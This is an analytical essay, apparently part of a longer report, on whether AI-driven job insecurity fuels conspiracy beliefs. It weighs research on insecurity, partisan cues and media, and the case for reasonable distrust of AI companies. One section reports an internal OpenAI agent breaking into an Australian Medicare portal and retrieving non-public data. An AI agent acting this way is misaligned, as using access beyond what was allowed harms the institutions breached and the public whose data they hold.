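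Only about 5% of the employees worried that their occupation would disappear, while 21% expected it to change a lot. Powerlessness was far more common, with 45% agreeing that voting was pointless because the parties do what they want anyway, and 60% that parties were interested only in their vote and not in their opinion. The sample included no self-employed or unemployed people, and only 6% of it had little education, compared with 22% of the working population. The researchers adjusted for sex, age and occupational position but not for education, even though less educated respondents scored higher on both powerlessness and conspiracy belief. Education may therefore explain some of the association between the two.

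It is also uncertain which came first, the insecurity or the belief, because participants answered only once. Thinking the pandemic was a plot against ordinary people might have made someone fear for their occupation. De Witte and colleagues admit that their article uses causal language too readily, and they think the influence may run both ways. They cite research in which conspiracy belief led over time to more political powerlessness and less participation. Believers would then have less of the control they wanted, and perhaps more reason to believe. Fear about work may also have political effects without any conspiracy theory, since Van Hootegem, Van Hootegem and colleagues (2021) connect job insecurity with political cynicism in *Work Is Political*.

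### Hardship and a country falling apart

Hattersley, Skipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Interplay Between Economic Hardship, Anomie, and Conspiracy Beliefs*, propose a different middle step: anomie, the sense that society is breaking down. In their theory, hardship makes people feel this way, the feeling makes conspiracy theories about immigrants more attractive, and the theories make people more hostile to immigrants. They tested this on 3,643 people in six studies in the United Kingdom and Ireland.

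The first two studies were surveys of 491 people in the UK and 493 in Ireland. The UK participants reported how often they had cut back in the past six months, for example by putting off buying clothes, and rated on a ladder how badly the cost-of-living crisis had hit them. The researchers measured anomie by asking about statements such as barely recognising what the country is becoming. One of the conspiracy statements was that non-European immigrants secretly work to destabilise the British economy. People in more hardship scored higher on both anomie and belief in conspiracies. In the UK survey, those who had cut back were no more prejudiced against immigrants than others, which makes it less likely that prejudice explains the link between hardship and conspiracy belief.

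The third study included 760 people from richer and poorer parts of the UK. Those from areas with more income deprivation reported more anomie, and people who reported more anomie tended to believe more in conspiracy theories. Because deprivation was measured by area, gloomy people exaggerating their own hardship can't explain the result, but people in poor and rich areas differ in many other ways that could.

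Two experiments dealt with that problem by making 790 people in the UK and 321 in Ireland either rich or poor members of a virtual society. They again found the expected pattern. Because the researchers decided who was poor, the participants' existing opinions can't explain a difference between the two groups. The later steps are less certain because the researchers didn't assign anomie, so people who felt that society was breaking down may have believed the conspiracy theories for some other reason. Being poor in a game for a few minutes is also very different from worrying about paying a mortgage.

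The last experiment, with 788 people in the UK, varied wealth in the virtual society and whether participants saw conspiracy material. Participants in hardship who saw the material reported stronger violent intentions towards immigrants. The effect on non-violent actions, such as boycotting organisations that support immigrants, was marginal. The researchers supplied the conspiracy theory in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, such theories come from other sources, so even if hardship makes people receptive, what they come to believe may depend on what they hear.

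For AI, the most useful part of this research is probably the first step, from hardship to a sense of social breakdown, because mass layoffs could produce the same reaction. The later steps may not carry over, because immigrants usually have less power than the people who believe conspiracy theories about them, whereas AI companies are among the richest organisations in the world.

### How strong the link is

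Any one of these studies could be a fluke or a special case. Biddlestone and colleagues combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants to measure how strongly unmet needs correlate with conspiracy belief in general. The average correlation was 0.14 for epistemic motives and 0.16 for both existential and social motives. All three correlations were statistically significant and varied considerably from study to study.

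A correlation of 0.16 is small. It means that existential motives and conspiracy belief share about 2.6% of their variation (0.16 squared). Suppose 200 people are split into the 100 who feel less safe and in control and the 100 who feel more so. With no correlation, 50 people from each group would be expected to rank in the top 100 for conspiracy belief. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 changes the expected numbers to about 55 from the less secure group and 45 from the more secure group, because the expected share of the less secure group is ½ + arcsin(0.16)/π, or about 0.55. Psychologists often use a simpler formula, ½ + r/2, which gives 58 and 42, but it treats both measures as yes-or-no questions and exaggerates the difference when people answer on a scale.

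Feeling insecure is therefore a very weak predictor of believing in a plot. A defender of the theory can reply that small effects matter when they reach many people at once. Suppose the most suspicious 10% of a population count as strong believers, and AI then makes everyone one standard deviation more insecure. If the whole correlation of 0.16 were causal, average belief would rise by 0.16 of a standard deviation, and the share of people above the original cut-off would rise from 10% to about 13%, an increase of almost a third.

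But probably not all of the correlation is causal. Biddlestone and colleagues found weaker, though still significant, relationships in experiments than in surveys. Part of the survey correlation may come from other things that make people both insecure and suspicious. Experiments may also understate the effect of real insecurity, since researchers can't ethically make people fear for their livelihoods for a year.

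The figure of 0.16 is also an average over internal and external threats, rather than a figure for job fear. Internal threats include anxiety and a lack of control over one's life, while external threats include danger from other groups and a lack of political influence. Biddlestone and colleagues expected external threats to matter more, because conspiracy theories are about dangerous people. An earlier meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.39 between conspiracy belief and seeing the world as a dangerous place. But someone who believes that powerful people are plotting against the public will naturally think the world is dangerous, so that correlation is less impressive than it looks. Fear of losing work to AI could count as either kind of threat, depending on whether a worker feels mostly anxious or mostly at the mercy of companies and governments.

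### The needs account applied to AI

Benjamin Dow applied this research to AI in The Skeptic in November 2026. He argues that AI tends to activate all three needs, which would make it an unusually good subject for conspiracy theories. His case is strong on uncertainty. Nobody knows how fast AI will improve or which occupations it will change or eliminate, and the people building the most advanced systems disagree sharply about what comes next. Warnings of catastrophe add to the uncertainty. An anxious worker can't resolve it by reading more, because the experts haven't resolved it.

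Control may matter even more, if the Flemish results apply here. Most office workers have no say in whether their employer buys an AI system or whether an AI company builds one. People who already think that parties ignore them may not see voting as much of a remedy. Dow doesn't claim that these needs are the only influences on conspiracy belief, and he presents no data on whether they lead people to believe theories about AI. The nearest evidence is Lin and colleagues' survey in Türkiye, in which anxiety about AI replacing jobs correlated strongly with AI conspiracy beliefs, but their scale for those beliefs may have partly measured fear.

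People were also suspicious of new technologies long before anyone worried about office automation. RAND's 2023 commentary gives the example of medieval metalworkers, whom others saw as agents of the ruling class or the supernatural. This suggests that AI would have attracted some conspiracy theories even if it threatened nobody's job.

The needs account is much better at explaining why people want a conspiracy theory about AI than which one they will choose. A frightened worker might accept that AI companies are destroying jobs on purpose, because this gives them someone to blame, or might prefer Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, because this relieves the fear. The account is hard to refute because it can explain either choice. De Witte and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Miller in which uncertainty was more strongly associated with conspiracy thinking among Republicans than among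 Democrats. Equally uncertain people may therefore believe different things depending on their politics.

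## The view that political leaders and prior distrust matter more

Many political scientists would start with those political differences and treat personal insecurity as secondary. They think some people are always more inclined than others to suspect plots, and that leaders and media influence which plots those people believe in. Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022), in *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, cite a large literature finding that people rarely accept a conspiracy theory unless they already tend to believe such theories and also like its content or its source. A layoff may not change either, so an accountant who has never suspected plots and loses their job to AI will probably blame the economy or the boss.

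### A stable disposition

If hard times make people believe conspiracy theories, the same person's belief should differ between good and bad months. In *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often*, Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024) asked 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten conspiracy theories, then invited them back every month from March to September 2021. Both countries had lockdowns then. About 91% of the variation in belief scores was between people, and the other 9% includes both individuals changing their minds and measurement error. Each theory gained a few believers and lost about as many. Williams and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with theories in which distressing events provoke conspiracy belief.

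But six months is a short time, and many participants' finances may not have changed much. The sample was young and well educated, and only 9% called themselves conservative. The ten theories were already circulating, so the study can't show how people react to new ones, which is more relevant to AI.

Conspiracy mentality also seems fairly stable. *Factors affecting conspiracy theory endorsement in paranoia* cites a correlation of 0.84 between 133 people's scores on two rounds of a standard questionnaire. But in a study that Williams and colleagues review, the correlation between July and November 2016, during an American presidential campaign, was only 0.56. Perhaps politics can change even this general disposition.

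### Little change through hard times

Uscinski and colleagues repeated, word for word, 37 questions about conspiracy theories from earlier American polls, the oldest from 1966. Belief in six of the theories had risen significantly, belief in 15 had fallen, and belief in the other 16 had not changed significantly. On average, belief fell by almost four percentage points. In six European countries that they polled in 2016 and 2018, belief rose in only one of 35 comparisons and fell in seven.

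They weren't testing the effect of economic shocks, but their data cover a severe one. American unemployment jumped to almost 15% in April 2020. That June, average conspiracy mentality was about the same as in 2012, and by October it was slightly lower. The share of Americans who thought powerful people had created and released the coronavirus on purpose was 31% in March and 27% in June. Conspiracy mentality did rise between 2012 and 2016, by 0.17 on a five-point scale, but unemployment was falling then. If economic shocks were a major cause of conspiracy belief, you would expect roughly the opposite pattern.

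These trends weaken the insecurity view but don't refute it. Government relief payments protected many American households from losing income in 2020. National averages can also hide an effect on the people who suffer most. Suppose one adult in ten becomes one standard deviation more insecure, and the whole correlation of 0.16 between existential motives and conspiracy belief is causal. Average conspiracy belief nationally would then rise by only 0.016 of a standard deviation, which no ordinary poll could detect. The trends are therefore good evidence against the idea that recessions cause large increases in conspiracy belief, but weak evidence against a small effect on the people who lose their jobs.

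Americans' suspicions of conspiracy have shifted between groups more than they have grown overall. Uscinski and colleagues asked Americans in 2012, 2016, 2018 and 2020 which of nine groups were likely to be working in secret against everyone else. Suspicion of corporations, international organisations and unions fell, while suspicion of the other six groups rose. The average number of groups people chose rose only slightly, from 2.56 to 2.70.

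Researchers had made up one of the 37 theories, which claimed that the US government was requiring compact fluorescent light bulbs because they make people more obedient. In 2011, 11% of Americans agreed with it, and in 2021, 12% did. The theory had no promoters and gained almost no believers in ten years, as this view would predict. The result is also a reason for caution when polling on AI, because about one person in nine may agree with a plot they have never heard of.

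### What a politician's accusation can do

Most people can't check for themselves whether AI threatens humanity or whether a voting machine is honest, so they may rely on signals from politicians they trust, which political scientists call elite cues. Lyons and Workman (2022), in *Explicit voter fraud conspiracy cues increase belief among co-partisans*, tested such cues on 2,111 Americans in November 2021. Each participant read one of five made-up news articles. In four of them, either a Democratic official in Kentucky or a Republican official in New Jersey said that the share of voters leaving the minor contests on their ballots blank had fallen from 3.98% in 2004 to 0.03% in 2020. In two of these, the official also accused the other party of rigging voting machines. The fifth article was about cooking.

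Democrats who read the explicit accusation against Republicans agreed with it more than Democrats who read about cooking (2.59 versus 1.90 on average, about 0.6 standard deviations). The effect was smaller among Republicans who read the accusation against Democrats (3.51 versus 3.26, about 0.2 standard deviations). Republicans were much more suspicious to begin with, perhaps because they had been hearing such claims for a year. The articles that only hinted at wrongdoing had no detectable effect.

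The accusations generally failed to convince the party they were aimed at, but they reduced confidence in elections among supporters of both parties. A politician's conspiracy theory can therefore damage trust in an institution even among people who don't believe the theory.

Two of the experiment's results fit this view poorly. When participants explained the change in their own words, only 8–10% mentioned fraud, whichever article they had read. The accusation may have made people more willing to agree with a statement without becoming their own explanation. Participants with a strong conspiracy mentality also didn't consistently respond more to the accusations, although on this view leaders should have the most influence over people who are already suspicious.

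Party cues also affect belief in conspiracy theories outside the United States. Turgeon and Freire (2025), in *Do Political Endorsements Affect Support for Conspiracy Theories?*, varied question wording in a survey of more than 10,000 Brazilians. Supporters of the Workers' Party believed a theory more when politicians on their own side endorsed it, and less when opponents did. Politicians can also reduce belief. *Legislator criticism of a candidate’s conspiracy beliefs reduces support for the conspiracy* reports an experiment about Marjorie Taylor Greene, who won a seat in Congress as an open supporter of QAnon, the theory that Trump was fighting a secret ring of child traffickers. Criticism of Greene from other politicians reduced participants' support for QAnon but not their support for her.

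Disposition and party seem to jointly influence belief in conspiracy theories. Yair, Hebel-Sela and colleagues, in *Conspiracy Thinking and Belief in Partisan Conspiracy Theories*, analysed six surveys from the United States and Israel, with almost 11,000 respondents. Conspiracy mentality predicted belief much better when a theory blamed the respondent's political opponents. Dolan (2026), in *New study reveals how political bias conditions the impact of conspiracy thinking*, reports their most extreme example, the theory that Democratic operatives were behind the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024. Fewer than 10% of the least conspiracy-minded Republicans believed it, compared with almost 80% of the most conspiracy-minded. Conspiracy mentality predicted belief in nonpartisan theories, such as a cover-up about aliens, equally well regardless of the respondent's party.

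### Supporters of losing parties

People whose party is out of power tend to suspect conspiracies more. Imhoff, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Conspiracy mentality and political orientation across 26 countries*, found this in two studies with 104,253 participants in total. Supporting a party outside the government was more strongly associated with conspiracy mentality than left–right position was. The pattern appeared almost entirely on the right, especially the far right.

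Losing an election may make people suspicious, but Imhoff and colleagues warn that suspicious people may also prefer parties that attack the establishment and rarely win. They found a stronger association when they asked how people had voted at the last election than when they asked how people intended to vote. We would expect this if defeat itself had an effect, but it doesn't prove that it did. In the United States, however, *Electoral fortunes reverse, mindsets do not* found that conservatives still had a stronger conspiracy mentality after the 2016 elections put their side in power (*r* between 0.21 and 0.31).

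Supporters of the insecurity view can also cite this finding as evidence, since losing an election is a loss of control. But the loss is political, and voters can experience it without any change in their income or job prospects.

Leaders may be able to keep their supporters suspicious even after winning. In early 2018, Romania's governing left-wing party was changing criminal procedure, supposedly to fight a "deep state" run by the financier George Soros, and conspiracy mentality was stronger on the left than on the right. By June 2019 it was stronger on the right. Imhoff and colleagues suggest that the party's rhetoric might explain the change, though the two samples also differed. Trump also holds power and still tells his supporters that a conspiracy is working against AI. Republicans would have little reason to believe him if suspicion came only from losing elections.

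### Fear without a story

*Creating Conspiracy Beliefs*, by Albarracín, Albarracín and colleagues, argues that fear and uncertainty encourage conspiracy belief but can't produce it on their own. An anxious person also needs a story about who is causing the danger. Media outlets supply one and make it seem plausible, and like-minded people confirm it. Some outlets may also make their audience more anxious. Albarracín and colleagues blame conservative media such as Fox News, Breitbart and InfoWars for much of this in the United States.

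They tested this theory with three surveys, an experiment on anxiety, an analysis of tweets, and a panel survey about the "deep state" during Trump's first impeachment. The emphasis on conservative media may partly reflect which conspiracy theories they chose. Two of the four in the first three surveys were that Barack Obama had faked his birth certificate and that illegal votes by immigrants had cost Republicans the popular vote. They might have identified different outlets if they had asked about plots by Republicans.

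The media account can also explain how belief might grow in one group while the national average stays flat. In PsyPost's *Conservative media use predicted increasing acceptance of COVID-19 conspiracies*, the researcher Dan Romer says followers of conservative media increasingly accepted conspiracy theories about the pandemic during 2020. Romer also thinks these outlets cater to people who are already prone to such beliefs. Social media may work similarly. *New research upends the conventional wisdom about social media’s influence on conspiracy* (Dolan, 2023) describes a study in which heavier social media use was associated with more conspiracy belief only among people who already had a strong conspiracy mentality.

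For AI, this account implies that a frightened office worker's beliefs depend on which story reaches them first. An equally frightened worker who never comes across a story might only worry.

### Poor evidence and no good answer

Another possibility is that people believe conspiracy theories mainly because they have seen bad evidence for them and never a good reply. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, contrast this idea with explanations based on psychological needs. Better evidence should change people's minds if they believe because of the evidence they have seen, but it should have little effect if they believe because they need to feel safe or certain, since that need would remain.

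When an AI model answered each believer's own evidence for a conspiracy theory, belief fell by about a fifth on average, which is hard to explain if needs prevent people from being persuaded by facts. Supporters of the needs account could point out that attempts to correct conspiracy theories have often failed, but Costello and colleagues think the corrections may have been too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two people can believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal may not address either person's reasons.

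Needs could still play a part in why people start believing, despite this result. A worried translator might find a theory about AI companies attractive because it explains the threat, but still give it up when someone shows that the evidence is poor. The information account also fits the stability that Williams and colleagues found, since people who rarely hear a good answer have little reason to change their minds.

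It fits well with the emphasis on leaders and media, who influence which evidence people see, but it is less pessimistic than the idea of a fixed disposition. Good answers to theories about AI may be especially scarce because the theories are new and experts disagree about AI's effects.

### What this view predicts about AI

If leaders and media matter most, belief in AI conspiracy theories should follow people's party and choice of media more closely than their exposure to automation. A retired Republican who trusts Trump should be about as likely to call AI risk a hoax as a Republican accounts clerk whose job could be automated, and a Democratic clerk in the same office should be much less likely. On the insecurity view, the two clerks should be similarly suspicious, though perhaps of different people, and the retiree should be less so.

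The prediction is clearest for the hoax theory, because Trump and Sacks have associated it with one political side. Party affiliation should matter less for the theory that companies and governments use AI to watch everyone, because neither party is its particular target.

No national poll has measured belief in these theories, so a direct comparison isn't yet possible. YouGov's September 2026 poll found a wide gap between Democrats and Republicans, which gives the political view some support, but the question was about danger rather than plots.

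The survey by Lin and colleagues in Türkiye suggests otherwise, because AI conspiracy beliefs correlated more strongly with job anxiety than with general conspiracy beliefs. We would expect the reverse if a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories were the main cause, though their scale includes fear, which may explain the result. A better test would survey the same people before and after a leader's accusation, and record their party, their news sources and how easily AI could do their work.

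### Two causes that may multiply

Supporters of the insecurity view can accept that leaders supply the stories but argue that insecure people are the most willing to believe them. The two effects would then multiply. Suppose 5% of secure people who haven't heard a theory would accept it if asked, insecurity doubles that share, and hearing the theory from a trusted leader triples it. Then 30% of insecure people who heard it from such a leader would believe it, compared with 20% if the effects only added up. In the multiplying case, mass layoffs would make a president's conspiracy theory more dangerous, even if layoffs alone produced few believers.

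Albarracín and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that conspiracy beliefs arise from a combination of anxiety and social influence. The last virtual-society experiment by Hattersley and colleagues, which combined hardship with conspiracy material, also gives this view some support. But it measured hostility, not whether hardship made the material more convincing, which is the relevant question here.

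Evidence from Pakistan goes against the reply. *Who do you believe?* (2020) reports a survey experiment in which people were more likely to believe a conspiracy theory when a party they liked endorsed it. Richer and urban respondents were swayed more by their own party than poorer and rural ones. Income isn't the same as security, and a well-paid programmer may fear AI more than a farmer. But if Americans respond the same way, Trump's claims about AI may be most persuasive to his more comfortable supporters.

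## The view that much of the suspicion is reasonable

People may also distrust AI developers because of what those developers have done. Both of these explanations leave this out, because they cover only the people who feel suspicious and the leaders they listen to. Someone who learns that an AI company has been quietly drafting its own safety law might wonder what else the company is doing, even if they have no money worries or favourite politician.

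### Generalists and particularists

Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to reject a conspiracy theory without examining its evidence. Generalists think it is, because they regard conspiracy theories as suspect as a class. Particularists think each theory should be judged on its own evidence, like any other explanation.

*Dimensions of Conspiracy*, Tsapos's 2025 doctoral thesis at Lund University, traces the dispute to Karl Popper. Popper argued that conspiracies rarely succeed and that much of what happens in society is an unintended result of people's actions, so explaining an event by finding the people who wanted it is usually a mistake. AI layoffs could fit this description. Thousands of employers might each cut a few jobs to save money, and together cause mass unemployment that none of them wanted.

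Charles Pigden replied to Popper in 1995 that people do conspire and that history is full of examples. He argued that anyone who believes the nightly news already believes some conspiracy theories. Daniel Cohnitz thinks Pigden misreads Popper, who was criticising a way of doing social science rather than every allegation of a plot. Either way, Popper's point is a reason not to assume a plot by default, but it doesn't rule out any particular one.

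In 1999, Brian Keeley tried to identify a group of conspiracy theories that people have no good reason to believe. The features he considered include contradicting the official account and assuming that the conspirators have wicked motives. Those two features alone can't place a theory in that group, because the Watergate allegations had both.

M. R. X. Dentith, a particularist, prefers to count any explanation that cites a conspiracy as a conspiracy theory. If the definition already includes irrationality, Dentith argues, a debate about whether a theory is true turns into a debate about whether it is "really" a conspiracy theory. Some social scientists' definitions create this problem. In *The future of conspiracy theory scholarship*, Trauthig, Martin and colleagues (2025) define conspiracy theories as false claims, although they also think inventing and sharing them can give marginalised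 people community and some power. On their definition, nobody could classify a new allegation about an AI company as a conspiracy theory until someone had investigated it.

Generalists have practical reasons too. Stokes (2026), in *There's more to conspiracy theories than meets the eye*, points out that every conspiracy theory accuses somebody, and that some have led to deaths. One of his examples is HIV denialism in Thabo Mbeki's South African government, to which hundreds of thousands of deaths have been attributed. Stokes suggests accepting that powerful people sometimes conspire but demanding far stronger evidence for a plot than for other explanations. We might miss the next Watergate as a result.

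In practice the two camps may disagree less than they seem to. Maarten Boudry and Giulia Napolitano even call generalism a straw man, though Tsapos and Dentith disagree. A particularist can also demand more evidence for a theory that needs many unlikely things to be true. The difference matters most before anyone has investigated. A journalist who hears that an AI company is secretly writing legislation has to decide whether to look into it, and a strict generalist would have a reason not to.

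### The label as a way to avoid an answer

People who call a claim a conspiracy theory usually mean that nobody needs to take it seriously. Dentith gives the example of George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who dismissed critics of the Iraq War as conspiracy theorists. David Coady compares the label to "heresy" in medieval Europe. The sociologists Ginna Husting and Martin Orr analysed popular and academic texts and found that writers use the label to shift attention from power, corruption and motive to the competence of whoever raised the question. Their analysis doesn't show how often this persuades readers.

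Stokes warns that a politician can escape scrutiny by calling an allegation a conspiracy theory, and that the person who made the allegation then loses the respect due to a rational being. This loss of respect is a greater danger for groups that powerful people have exploited before, since they have better grounds than most for suspecting exploitation again.

Someone who complains that AI companies influence their own regulation could easily be dismissed as a conspiracy theorist. Trump and Sacks instead call people who ask for safety rules the conspirators. Both responses judge the speaker rather than answer the argument. But critics can also use this point to avoid defending their claims. A person who says "you only call it a conspiracy theory to silence me" still has to produce evidence.

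### Anthropic's confidential bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block an AI model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

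Safety advocates found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they checked, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests seem to have outweighed its safety concerns.

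Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted the company's published proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a starting point. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei said in December that he hadn't read the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that the company's position on regulation hadn't changed.

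These replies make a sinister plan less likely, since the ideas behind the draft were already public. But they don't fully answer the critics, because the promised rewrite concerns state laws, while the two main complaints in Hashim's comparison were about unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. One can reasonably conclude that even a company known for asking for regulation will ask for rules it can accept.

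### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff at the agency that runs the portal didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

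The government heard nothing for 83 days. OpenAI told reporters it had learned of the breach only in August, which would account for up to 54 of those days, but after recording the breach it waited at least 29 more before telling the government. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information or patient records. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that the Australian government had no such evidence either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

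Carelessness seems a better explanation than a cover-up, because a company determined to hide the breach would probably not have reported it. But trust depends on competence as well as honesty. Given the dates, Australians can now reasonably doubt that OpenAI is able to supervise its agents or will promptly admit when they do damage.

### Political money and predictions of job loss

AI companies and their executives also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that favours lighter AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network argues that differing state laws would slow American innovation and help China. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action,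 which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry doesn't lobby as a single bloc, but voters may reasonably object to companies paying to influence who writes the rules that govern them.

Executives' warnings about job losses cause a different kind of suspicion, because companies such as Amodei's also sell AI that does office work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the obvious response to warnings about AI's future power: "Then why are you racing to build it?" Amodei cites widespread job losses as one reason for federal action. According to EconoTimes, he opposes a unilateral pause but would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined. If one company stops alone, its rivals may take its customers and build the same thing. This difficulty is real, but every company in the race can cite it as a reason to keep going, so the public can learn little from it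 about anyone's sincerity.

### Do the warnings serve profits?

The journalist Brian Merchant (2026) argues in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that fear of extinction is displacing Trump's story of AI as an instrument of national power, and that this leaves Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". If superintelligence might destroy humanity, somebody has to deal with the danger, and the companies that offer to do so could become worth trillions. Merchant also notes that the term "artificial intelligence" began as a sales device. The computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1973 that he invented it when he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

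In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour similarly argues that warnings of extinction make AI companies' work seem to deserve enormous investment and distract from damage AI is already doing. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers, including economic disruption, and calls the timing no coincidence. The timing is weak evidence, because investors probably started negotiating well before the essay appeared, and a company that raises money so often will publish many things shortly before a funding round.

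The blogger Scott Alexander considers all such theories clearly false. His *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. Amodei himself was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

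This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the fear. However, academics who study AI may also gain money and prestige if people think it is momentous, and some people who resign in protest stay in the industry. Jan Leike, who accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety in his 2024 resignation post, soon joined Anthropic. But financial interest can also encourage people to be reassuring about AI. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

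Merchant's argument still holds against most of this, because it doesn't require anyone to be lying. Amodei can sincerely fear catastrophe while his company profits from the impression that its product is immensely powerful. How the companies act when safety would cost them money is better evidence of their motives than what they say about extinction. By that standard, Anthropic's record is mixed. In September, Amodei asked companies to slow down, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. In October, the public learned that Anthropic's draft law was easier on developers than the one before Congress.

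### Two claims compared

A suspicious worker might claim that AI companies lobby to weaken rules that would cost them money, or that they build AI to make people dependent on a basic income.

The first claim could be true with hardly any secrecy. Much lobbying is public, and when Anthropic shared a draft confidentially with a few congressional offices, someone leaked it to the press. That leak doesn't prove that secrets always come out, because we never hear about the ones that are kept. The second claim can be true only if everyone who knows the real purpose stays quiet. Suppose each of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it each year, independently of the others. The chance that *N* people keep the secret for *t* years is then 0.999 to the power *N* × *t*. Over five years, that is about 0.7% for 1,000 people and about 95% for ten.

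A believer can therefore defend the second claim by restricting the plot to a few chief executives. But then the thousands of engineers and investors who build and pay for AI must have other reasons for doing so, such as salaries, curiosity and profit, and those reasons are probably enough to explain what the executives do as well. The people Alexander lists as having left AI companies could have denounced their old employers, but they warned about catastrophe, not about a plan to create dependence.

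The claims also differ in how they could be proved wrong. A company that consistently supported strict and expensive rules would be a counterexample to the first. Amodei says he has supported tighter laws in several states, so the claim is too sweeping if it means every company on every occasion. The claim that AI companies often lobby for rules that suit them is much safer. Believers in the second claim can treat an executive's support for basic income as proof, and silence about it as concealment. To make the claim testable, they would have to say in advance what they expect to find, such as internal plans that make dependence a goal, and give up the claim if leaks and court cases kept revealing ordinary commercial motives.

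Ordinary motives already explain what both claims try to explain. Rules cost money, so companies try to soften them. Employers will pay for software that does the work of expensive staff, so companies build it. Page Hedley, once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, told the New Yorker that when he proposed cooperation between AI developers, Brockman kept returning to how to raise more money and how to win. It is also unclear what the companies would gain from people depending on a basic income, since the state would pay it and might well tax the companies to fund it.

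Popper distinguished between what people cause and what they intend. Amodei has said publicly that he expects AI to eliminate a great many jobs, and his company continues to build it. A worker can hold that against him without believing that he intends the job losses, and anyone who called that worker a conspiracy theorist would avoid the complaint.

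## Does insecurity cause conspiracy belief?

People who feel insecure are slightly more likely than others to believe conspiracy theories, as De Witte and colleagues found among Flemish employees and Biddlestone and colleagues found across 279 studies. Insecurity may cause the belief, but the belief could also cause insecurity, or something else, such as a poor education, could cause both. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations with experiments and repeated surveys of the same people. Most of this research concerns money worries or general anxiety, so it tests the link from job fear to conspiracy belief only indirectly.

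### Making people feel powerless or poor

If a lack of control makes people believe conspiracy theories, weakening their sense of control in a laboratory should make them more suspicious. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) combined the published and unpublished studies of this idea in *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* The average effect was *d* = −0.05, which was not statistically significant. A difference that small would put about 52% of one group above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

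In the Amsterdam metro experiment, students who remembered being in control were less suspicious than everyone else. But Stojanov and Halberstadt found that the effect of threatening people's control was not significantly larger when researchers compared powerless people with people who felt in control, rather than with people in a neutral state. The method of threat made no significant difference either. However, researchers were more likely to find the predicted effect when they asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they asked about plots in general. Perhaps a threat can make people suspect a particular culprit without making them more conspiracy-minded overall. Theories about AI companies are specific, so a threat to people's control might still increase belief in them.

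Defenders of the insecurity view can reply that remembering a helpless moment for a few minutes is very different from wondering for months whether one's job will survive. Even sceptics accept much of this. In *Do stress, depression, and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories?*, Fox, Williams and Hill think the most credible experiment would make people feel substantially threatened, assign them to groups at random and measure their beliefs about the real world. They know of no experiment that clearly does all three, partly because it would be hard to run ethically. In the experiment closest to job fear, by Radnitz and Underwood, participants who wrote about how the US financial crisis had affected them found a conspiracy slightly more believable as an explanation of events in a made-up story.

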